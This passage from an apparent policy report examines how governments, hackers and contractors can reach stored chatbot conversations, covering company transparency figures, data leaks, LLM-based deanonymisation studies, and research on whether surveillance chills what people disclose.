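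Anthropic also publishes its preservation requests, which OpenAI leaves out of its counts. Investigators asked Anthropic to preserve data from 29 accounts but demanded content from only eight. They may have demanded more in 2026, or never followed up. Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that preservation requests "quietly defeat the 'delete' button". OpenAI's figures don't show how often this happens to ChatGPT users.

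Anthropic's numbers may be low partly because it generally tells an agency that wants a business customer's data to ask the customer first. If the nurse's hospital gave her access to Claude, the police might serve their warrant on the hospital, which publishes no transparency report.

### What each company requires

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal process for content | A warrant or equivalent from US authorities | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant | "Appropriate" process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant |
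| Notice to the user | Before disclosure, with exceptions; later if a gag order expires | When an agency requests data, with exceptions | No promise |
| Emergencies | May disclose to prevent death or serious injury | May disclose to prevent imminent physical harm or death | No stated rule |
| Grounds for refusal | Request doesn't specify the account, records and period | Request is overly broad or vague | Request is overly broad or vague, or doesn't identify the user |

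Of the three companies, only OpenAI expressly requires a warrant for content. Critics have noticed the loose wording of the Grok policy, but Anthropic's policy doesn't expressly require a warrant either. Anthropic's transparency reports do give a search warrant as the example of a demand for content, and SpaceXSI could likewise argue that only a warrant is "appropriate" for prompts. The wording would matter most if courts decided that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, because users would then depend more on what each company had promised.

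*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares the public policies of six American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all promise to tell users about government requests for their data, subject to exceptions. The researchers found no such promise from xAI (now SpaceXSI). xAI does have a policy for law enforcement, which the researchers did not find, but it doesn't mention telling users about requests either.

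The exceptions can be wide. Meta and OpenAI may both withhold notice when they consider it "counterproductive". OpenAI gives the example of a hijacked account, where a warning might reach the intruder instead of the owner. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many users it notified, how many gag orders it received or how many it challenged, so outsiders cannot check how often they keep their promise to notify users.

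Google says it tries to narrow overly broad requests and sometimes objects to producing any data. Narrowing a request can protect a user more than refusing it, because police who receive three days of a three-year chat history may not come back for the rest. A count of answered requests does not distinguish this partial disclosure from a full one.

OpenAI's policy has separate rules for its Irish company. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge even for a name or an email address, and authorities elsewhere must generally go through their governments. Cheon and colleagues found this version of the policy, dated January 2026, still on OpenAI's website in October, when the EU's e-Evidence Regulation had applied for almost two months. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, OpenAI must answer European Production Orders whether or not its policy mentions them.

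### Secret American demands

The table of OpenAI's requests leaves out national security letters and orders or directives under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Companies can publish the number of these demands only in bands, and the law allows several formats. OpenAI reports them all together every six months, in bands of 250. Anthropic reports a full year at a time in bands of 100, but has to wait a year before publishing.

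OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. The true number of demands could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the 75 content requests police sent it in the same period. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for both 2023 and 2024. Twitter sued for the right to publish its exact numbers, but an appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

Even so, the bands set an upper limit. If OpenAI's band covers every account from which the agencies collected data, the agencies collected data from at most 249 accounts in those six months. They had almost 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025, so ChatGPT would have been a minor source. It is unclear, however, whether the band includes accounts that the agencies added under a directive OpenAI had received earlier.

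A company that has received no secret demands can say so. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, reported "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025. OpenAI's report for late 2024 had no national security section, but its report for late 2025 did. This change is weak evidence that OpenAI had received its first secret demand, although some readers treat such changes as a hint of one. OpenAI may have adopted a fuller format as it grew, and a reported range that starts at zero does not show that it received any demands.

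### Which country, and how many people?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not break their counts down by country, so users cannot tell how many requests came from their own government. It is also unclear whether the 146 content requests came almost entirely from American police or included a large share from governments that prosecute people for their opinions. Automattic publishes a breakdown by country and describes some of the requests. In one case, Norwegian police asked why it had suspended several accounts, and it gave them no information. According to Abdalla, the Global Network Initiative is preparing a study of how governments use legal process to obtain data from generative AI companies. The study may fill some of these gaps.

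The number of requests is also a poor measure of how many people each one affects. Over six months in late 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests. If each request produced data from at least one different account, the largest request could have covered at most 23 accounts. By the same calculation, the largest non-content disclosure covered at most 162. So none of the requests OpenAI counted in that period was a reverse prompt search that produced a list of thousands of users.

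But OpenAI doesn't count the people whose chats it searched without finding a match. The Maine warrant, for example, would add only one account to the figures. The figures also don't show how much of each log the police received, since a request for one afternoon's prompts counts the same as one for a user's entire history.

The counts also exclude demands from private litigants. OpenAI handles civil subpoenas through a separate process (OpenAI, 2026), so its government figures do not include the 20 million conversations a court ordered it to produce for the New York Times and other plaintiffs. Reports that companies make without being asked are also excluded, such as the more than 200 referrals over possible violence that Rijo describes.

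### Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Google, Microsoft and Meta have published counts of government requests for years, but they combine their chatbots with their other products, so a demand for someone's Gemini history goes into the same total as a demand for a Gmail account. Google's *Global requests for user information* covers requests from agencies worldwide except American national security demands, which Google reports separately. *Google User Data Requests*, an independent site that charts the company's data, shows that Google breaks the figures down by country and type of legal process. On those points Google's figures are more detailed than OpenAI's, but they don't show whether police have ever asked for a Gemini conversation.

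Google could probably separate them. Its *Transparency Report* already gives separate figures for large business customers, including organisations that have bought Workspace, Google's office software, for more than 50 people. If the nurse's hospital were one of these customers, a request for its data would be counted in that category. A request for the Gemini chats in her personal account would be counted only in the overall total.

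European law has forced Google to provide a different breakdown. In Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025, a table of orders to disclose users' data in cases about illegal content has columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but none for Gemini. Of the 50 orders, 44 are in a "multi-services" column, which includes orders for Google account information.

A single warrant may cover someone's email, location and chatbot history, which makes requests hard to count by product. Google could count the warrant once in the overall total and again under each product it covers, with a note that the product figures overlap. Since American police generally need a warrant for prompts, the chatbot figure would also give the public a rough idea of how often judges approve searches of chatbot logs.

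SpaceXSI gives no counts of government data requests on its law enforcement page. DeepSeek and ByteDance appear to have published no counts of Chinese government demands for data from their chatbots.

### Access without a request

Providers' figures include only the demands they receive. When police take conversations from a suspect's own device, the company may never know. FBI agents found Bradley Heppner's Claude chats by searching his home in November 2025, so the seizure would not be among the two content requests Anthropic reported for that period. Data that governments obtain by hacking a server or buying from a broker would not appear in the figures either.

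Direct access leaves a bigger gap in the published figures, because an agency with its own connection can collect data without sending requests. Vodafone, an international phone company, said in its first report on government surveillance, in 2014, that authorities in a small number of countries had their own access to its network, so it had no individual demands to count. Yandex's figures have the same limitation for any service the FSB is connected to, so a low count there would not show that the agency reads few conversations.

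## What security risks does a large store of conversations create?

Criminals and foreign spies can get conversation logs without a warrant or other valid legal request. They may find an unprotected database, buy chats that a browser extension copied, recruit an employee or pose as police officers. Many chatbot users have already had their conversations exposed or sold. The best-documented cases of recruited employees and forged police requests come from social networks and phone makers, but chatbot providers have similar weaknesses.

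### Databases left open

Wiz found DeepSeek's unprotected database in January 2025, within minutes of starting to check the company's public websites for weak points. The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. One conversation can produce many log entries, so the number of users affected is unknown.

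A much larger leak came from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and stores the conversations itself. Its makers had set up their online storage so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read it. In 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a researcher says he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some of the users had asked for help writing suicide notes. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) instead reports 406 million records from more than 18 million users.

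The company fixed the error within hours of hearing about it on 20 January 2026, but the data may have been exposed for a long time before then, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The researcher found the same flaw in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he tested.

In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the files.

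No one appears to have publicly reported a theft of the main store of conversations from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But a user can't rely on these companies' security if she reaches their models through another company. If the nurse had asked Claude about the memo through Chat & Ask AI, strangers could have read her question however well Anthropic protected its own copy.

Suppliers can also leak non-content data. In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, which analysed website traffic for OpenAI, and took names, email addresses, approximate locations and user IDs, according to a complaint described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). OpenAI said the breach exposed no chats.

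### Shared links, trackers and browser extensions

When a user shares a chat, the provider creates a web page that anyone with the link can read and that search engines may find. In August 2025 a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and Google had indexed, according to Slashdot's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The conversations included discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems.

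OpenAI withdrew the option that let search engines list shared chats, but copies survived elsewhere. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes conversations that a researcher found on the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. In July 2026, at least 200 shared Claude chats appeared in Google's results, some containing CVs and health details, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*.

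Chats can leak even if the user never shares them. Many chatbot websites contain trackers, pieces of code that report visitors' behaviour to advertising or analytics companies. In May 2026, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbot sites by asking harmless and sensitive questions and recording what the browser sent out. Twenty-one sites passed the conversation's title to a tracker, and nine passed on the prompt word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address.

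Much of this seems accidental. Trackers commonly collect page titles, and on a chatbot site the title may summarize the user's question. The nurse's page might be titled "Reporting hidden ward infections". PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI sent users' queries to both companies without consent. In August OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms saying prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

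Browser extensions can take whole conversations. In December 2025, Koi exposed extensions that did this, including Urban VPN Proxy, which people installed to protect their privacy. It had more than six million users on Chrome, and related extensions from the same publisher brought the total to about eight million. An update in July 2025 began copying prompts and replies from ten chatbot services, even when the VPN was off. The publisher shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker, which sold analysis based on it. Encryption on the way to the provider did not protect the conversations, and sealed servers would not have either, because the extension read the text inside the browser.

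### Reviewers and insiders

Some people read chats as part of their job. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors may see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but admits that sensitive details can get through.

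According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the reviewers also sometimes see a summary of the user's memories, which may indicate where she lives and what she has used the chatbot for. A summary that mentioned the nurse's ward could undo much of the protection that hiding her name gave her. Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers for some chats.

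Later in September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled users about their privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

In 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that under planned protections only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". He was describing safety checks still in development, so the statement doesn't strictly contradict the later use of contractors to improve the model, but a user could easily have read it as a promise that nobody else would see her chats.

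There is no public evidence that an OpenAI contractor has sold chats or passed them to a government. But governments have recruited insiders at other companies. American prosecutors say that in 2015 a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up the data of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 whose data the Saudi police had also sought through emergency requests. If the prosecutors are right, the Saudi government used an employee to get around the company's review of those requests.

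### Abusing official access

In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into US phone companies. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that American investigators had requested under court orders. China denied responsibility.

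The press reported that the hackers had reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. These systems are valuable to spies because they can show whom the FBI is watching. If a Chinese agent's number were on the list, Beijing could warn him. But the hackers may not have entered through the wiretap systems, since officials also blamed poorly protected network equipment. An older case in Greece is better evidence that interception tools can themselves be dangerous. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly activated interception functions in Vodafone's exchanges and tapped more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

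American chatbot companies probably don't have to build such tools. Russia's SORM system creates a much greater risk, because an intruder who took over the security service's terminal could collect data from every connected company. The equipment keeps no record of its use, so investigators would struggle to find out whose messages the intruder had taken.

Criminals can also deceive a provider that reviews each request. In 2021 hackers sent forged emergency requests to Apple and Meta, apparently from police email accounts they had taken over. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that both companies supplied some users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The hackers used such information to harass people and prepare fraud. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were offering stolen government email accounts for sending forged emergency requests.

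Emergency requests attract criminals because they don't require a judge's approval and because a provider may fear that someone will die if it takes time to check one. Apple received 1,162 emergency requests in the second half of 2020 and supplied data in response to 93% of them.

A provider can reduce the risk by calling the police force on a number it has found independently. Online portals for police also help, but in September 2025 Google found that someone had created a fraudulent account in its portal. Google said that the person had made no requests and obtained no data. In the EU, a provider may have only eight hours to answer an emergency order from a court in a country it rarely deals with. The e-Evidence Regulation provides for a secure computer system for exchanging orders, which should make forgery harder.

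### Reading a million conversations

Until recently, a thief or an intelligence agency with a huge collection of chats would have struggled to use most of it. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, to read a million conversations averaging 1,500 words. A language model priced at 50 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) could process the same text for about $1,000. These figures are assumptions, but even a price a hundred times higher would be trivial for a government.

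The model could summarise each conversation, list everyone who mentioned debts or an affair, and rank the users by how useful they might be to a blackmailer or a recruiter.

ChatGPT's Memory feature already summarizes users' chats. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison on how much these summaries reveal. Someone who stole them could find promising targets without reading the chats.

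### What can a model work out about someone?

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages in the full collection contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then used an open-weight model to infer users' country, gender and age group from the rest.

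They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalises both false matches and missed ones and is 1 for perfect results. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a history usually contained enough to identify country and gender. Among 212 Indian users, the model scored 0.52 when predicting how they had voted in 2024, compared with 0.46 when it used their Google searches.

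The errors followed stereotypes. The model often took technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It identified only half of the women correctly and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An agency that trusted such profiles could misjudge many people, particularly those who do not fit a stereotype.

Personality seems harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' predictions with people's scores on a short personality questionnaire. For the statement "is reserved", the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.052 with people's answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models were older than today's, but the result is a reason to doubt any claim that a chat log reveals someone's whole character.

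Models are better at identifying who wrote anonymous text if they can search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess in the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers argue that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but that the low cost now makes it practical to search for people in bulk.

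These users were probably easier to identify than most, because they had chosen not to be anonymous. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used material closer to a chatbot log. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person, and removed direct identifiers. The best models named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Six of the set-ups were right in 89–97% of the cases where they expressed high confidence, so an attacker could discard most of the bad guesses.

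Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still succeeded in 85% of them. Replacing identifying facts with false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but it would make a log less useful as evidence.

The danger for ordinary users is probably lower than these results suggest, because the 822 interviews described people who had published information about themselves. The researchers verified matches for only 43 (3.4%) of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released, although they could not check how many others the models had identified correctly. The nurse's risk would depend in large part on whether her ward and job appeared online.

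An agency that gets a log directly from OpenAI usually has the account details, so it doesn't need a model to find the user's name. These experiments matter more when somebody obtains chats without names, such as the 20 million that OpenAI turned over in the New York Times case or the ones its contractors read.

### Officials, soldiers and engineers

A foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from chats that contain no secrets. A soldier might ask about vaccinations for a particular country, a diplomat might ask for help with a negotiating letter, and an engineer might paste in an error message from a weapons system. Their logs could also show who has money problems or resents a superior, which would help the service recruit informants.

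People with access to sensitive information sometimes enter it into chatbots. In 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools from its devices. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA had uploaded government contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT.

Even the small share of chats that users make public may be useful to spies. According to the AI Incident Database, a researcher who collected archived chats wrote that he could search them for companies whose employees had accidentally disclosed sensitive information. The Claude chats he examined also included the full name of each chat's creator. There appears to be no public case of a foreign intelligence service using a provider's logs to recruit someone, but neither the service nor the victim would be likely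 to announce it.

Governments have acted on the risk without waiting for such a case. By mid-February 2025 many countries and organisations had banned DeepSeek, according to Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025). Taiwan barred its government agencies from using the service, Australia ordered it off federal government devices, and the US Navy told its members not to use it. India's finance ministry told staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on office devices. Including ChatGPT makes sense because Indian officials are foreigners under American surveillance law.

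Such bans are easy to justify for official work, because the Chinese government could demand the data even if DeepSeek protected it perfectly from hackers. They offer less protection when officials use personal phones to ask about private matters, such as a divorce. A ban on the app does not have to cover a DeepSeek model that a ministry runs on its own computers.

Stored chats can also expose a government's own covert operations. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations against critics at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the operations were part of a "large-scale,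 resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

OpenAI was able to report this because it could read the user's conversations. If he had edited the reports with a model on his own computer, the company would not have known about them. But the public has to rely on OpenAI's interpretation, and the same access would let a provider examine dissidents as closely as it examines the officials who pursue them.

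### Does police access make the store more dangerous?

Investigators have sought or used chatbot logs in serious cases, including the child abuse investigation behind the Maine warrant and the case of the Florida man who described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. It is hard to say how often logs decide a case, because neither the police nor the providers publish figures.

Security specialists often argue that any channel built for the police will also attract criminals and spies. Salt Typhoon and the forged emergency requests support this argument, but some channels add more danger than others. OpenAI stores conversations for its own purposes, so hackers would have a reason to attack it even if police could not demand chats. A forger who deceived its staff with a fake warrant for one account would usually get only that account. A permanent connection like SORM could expose everyone's conversations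 to whoever took control of it.

Laws that require companies to store everyone's messages also add to what a thief can steal. Longer storage would help investigators when a crime comes to light only after a provider has deleted the evidence, a problem that preservation requests only partly solve. But it would leave millions of innocent people's conversations open to theft for the sake of a few investigations. Targeted warrants are therefore much easier to justify than direct access or compulsory storage.

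## Do people confide less in chatbots when they expect to be watched?

Some people probably confide less when they expect to be watched, but nobody appears to have measured how much the prospect of government access changes what users tell a chatbot. The best evidence on surveillance dates from 2013, when people seem to have looked up fewer sensitive subjects on Wikipedia and Google after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American monitoring. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful speech or inquiry because they think someone is watching. But chatbot users often say they worry about privacy and confide anyway.

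### What people tell chatbots

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 300 people in the United States and four European countries had requested from OpenAI and donated. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Users revealed personal data in 35% of them. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounted for another 5.7%. The share about health was a third higher with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, than with the older GPT-3.5.

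The participants wrote most of their chats before they knew about the study, so it can't have inhibited them much. But they were all regular users, with at least 100 conversations each, and they gave their histories to strangers for $5, which people with more to hide probably declined to do. A model also did the labelling, and its judgements about personal data were right in 79% of the cases the researchers checked.

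People also disclose a lot when they have been told that others will see it. WildChat, a public collection of millions of conversations, came from a free chatbot whose users knew from a notice that researchers would share what they typed. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), users in open collections like this one discussed health conditions and entered email addresses and passport numbers. The number of people who left after reading the notice is unknown.

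Chatbots encourage people to say more. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions or questions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for a father. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, though a few held back.

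### Who users think can read their chats

In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents also doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third had discussed their finances.

Many users also know little about what happens to their chats. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed 3,270 British adults, about a third of whom used chatbots at least weekly. Most of these regular users did not know that companies could train models on their chats. Half said they removed or changed sensitive details before sending a message, and most said they shared nothing sensitive. The donated histories suggest that such answers understate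 what people disclose, although the histories came from a different group of people. Users may also not think of a question as sensitive when they ask it, as the nurse might see hers as a question about work.

People who say they worry about being watched but still confide in chatbots may be sincere about the worry. Someone who needs an answer tonight may accept a risk she dislikes, especially if the harm seems remote and she has nobody else to ask.

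Few studies look at fear of government access in particular. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) interviewed women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine feared government access, while 15 were comfortable or neutral. The fear has some basis, since in 2022 police in Nebraska used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and prosecutors charged both. Every woman in the study had used a chatbot, so the study could not count women who avoided chatbots out of fear.

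### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Together they had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks of June 2013 and another to the months after:

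views in a month = starting level + a × (months since the start) + b × (1 if after the leaks, otherwise 0) + c × (months since the leaks) + error

Here *a* is the earlier trend, *b* is the immediate rise or fall, and *c* is the change in the trend.

| | Immediate change | Monthly trend |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 articles | Down 995,085 views, over 30% | No significant change |
| Without the article on Hamas | Down 693,617 views, just under 25% | From a rise of 41,421 to a fall of 26,092 |
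| All of English Wikipedia | Down about 15% | Still rising |

Penney removed the Hamas article because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic in two of the months. Removing it was reasonable, but the lasting decline appears only when the article is excluded. Since Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that June, he attributed about ten percentage points of the immediate fall to something specific to these subjects.

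The Signpost's largely favourable review, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), pointed out that the figures cover only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's total for all of Wikipedia covered every platform, so the move to phones could explain part of the difference in the long-term trends, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month.

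The study faced harsher criticism in court. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over its surveillance and used Penney as an expert witness. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that traffic to 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Excluding the article on Hamas, combined traffic peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. He argued that Penney's model assumed a single break in June and would have attributed earlier changes to the leaks. He also found no long-term decline when he added data up to 2018.

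In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney argued that Salzberg had relied on articles that few people would worry about reading, such as those on Iran and Pakistan. Traffic to articles on the four subjects that survey participants rated most sensitive had risen until June and then dropped. But one of the four was ammonium nitrate, whose article had 138,363 views in April, the month a Texas fertiliser plant that stored the chemical exploded. That was nearly three times the average for March and May. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found the drop. He also compared models that placed the break in March, April, May or June, and maintained that the comparison disproved the bombing theory.

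Salzberg's count of individual peaks is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because a noisy series can peak in any month and still fall in June. The Boston Marathon bombing in April is a more serious problem, because interest in bombs would have faded by summer even without Snowden's disclosures. The data support a short-term chilling effect of uncertain size better than a permanent one.

### Google searches in eleven countries

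*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some came from the same department's monitoring list, some were embarrassing but harmless, and the rest were among Google's most popular searches that year. Nearly 6,000 people rated how likely a term was to get someone into trouble with the American government or with a friend.

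After the leaks about NSA surveillance, Google searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% relative to other search terms. The fall was larger in the United States than elsewhere. People outside the country also searched less for terms that could cause trouble with a friend. The estimate has varied between versions of the work. In a summary published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker put the American fall at about 5%.

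This study better accounts for the Boston bombing. The researchers still found a fall when they used only the five weeks on either side of the leaks, a period that began after the bombing. They found none when they ran the same test for June 2012. They also controlled for news coverage of Snowden and the NSA, but their count of stories was the same for every term in a given country and week, so it couldn't rule out the effect of news that affected only the sensitive terms.

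Google published only an index of relative popularity, so the number of lost searches is unknown. Some people may have searched elsewhere, such as on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. DuckDuckGo's traffic was only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are a small part of the total, so it could still have handled many of them.

Surveys suggest that most people did not change how they used the internet in response to government surveillance. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 17% of Americans who had heard of the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a survey of Muslim Americans in which 77.2% knew no other Muslims who had changed how they used the internet.

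In a later chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker argue that such research establishes that a chilling effect exists, so governments can move on to deciding what to do about it. That is a fair conclusion about internet searches in the months after a major scandal, but it is less clear that the effect lasts or that it applies to chatbots.

Commercial data collection may have a similar effect. After Google began combining users' data across its services in 2012, sensitive searches fell by 3–7% relative to other searches for a month or two, and health searches fell most. A study that only tells chatbot users their words will be stored therefore can't show how they would react to police access.

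### Experiments with chatbots

The closest experiments test the effects of chatbot memory or privacy warnings, not police access. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that claimed to remember its users with one that treated every conversation as a first meeting. When the first conversation was about feelings, people felt more comfortable confiding in the one that seemed to forget them. When it was about facts, that difference disappeared, and people got more enjoyment from the one that claimed to remember them. The researchers logged both groups' messages, but the chatbots differed both in how familiar they seemed and in whether they appeared to keep conversations, so the experiment can't separate those two effects.

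*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) gave computer science students a simulated ChatGPT, first without and then with a panel that pointed out sensitive details and offered to disguise them. The study doesn't directly test whether people confide less when they expect to be watched, because the panel warned students about what they wrote, not about who might read it. Students may also have behaved differently the second time because they had already done one set of tasks.

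In a 2014 experiment, researchers at the University of Southern California told some participants that an animated interviewer was automatic and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more openly. This suggests that news of human reviewers could make people more guarded with chatbots. The experiment doesn't show whether the possibility of a police officer reading the log months later would have the same effect.

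Public usage figures also show no clear sign that people are confiding less. ChatGPT has kept growing since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, despite wide coverage of warrants and police referrals. But a service can gain users while existing ones stop raising certain subjects. OpenAI could check by using Penney's method to compare the weekly share of conversations about subjects such as drugs or suicide before and after a well-known case.

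### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to isolate the effect of government access. To do so, researchers could randomly assign people who already use a chatbot to see one of four notices, identical except for one sentence:

- the company stores your conversations;
- the company stores them, and its staff may read some;
- the company stores them, and police may obtain them with a warrant;
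- the company stores them, and may report you to the police without a warrant.

Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of police access beyond that of storage. Participants should bring their own questions, because people have little reason to hide an invented problem. Software could count sensitive subjects and identifying details without showing the researchers the text. In a follow-up survey, the researchers could ask participants what they had decided not to type, and whether they had asked a friend, a doctor or another chatbot instead.

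The study would have to be large. If 10% of users would normally ask about their health during the trial and the police notice reduced this to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interviews with a few dozen users could not reveal it, so their failure to find widespread self-censorship is little evidence against an effect of this size.

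A provider could recruit that many people in an afternoon, but the trial might discourage someone in danger from asking for help. The provider would need to exclude people known to be at risk and tell every participant where to find confidential support.

### Who might stop asking

Even if the average effect is small, the effect could be large among people with the most to fear. Someone who is in the country illegally may avoid asking how to report an abusive employer. A drug user may not ask whether two substances are dangerous together, and a woman in a state that bans abortion may not describe her bleeding after taking pills. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves because of the leaks, though members who felt strongly about surveillance may have been more likely to reply.

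Even a slight effect would deter many people from talking about suicide. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week do so with ChatGPT. If fear of a police visit stopped 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week. The harm would depend on whether they turned to a crisis line or a friend instead, and on how well the chatbot would have answered.

People are sometimes better off confiding less in a chatbot. The nurse would be better off taking her memo to a lawyer, who has a duty of confidentiality that no chatbot has. Users who leave out names and workplaces also have less to lose if the company is hacked. But for people who can't afford a lawyer or who fear their doctor, the only alternative to a chatbot may be telling no one.

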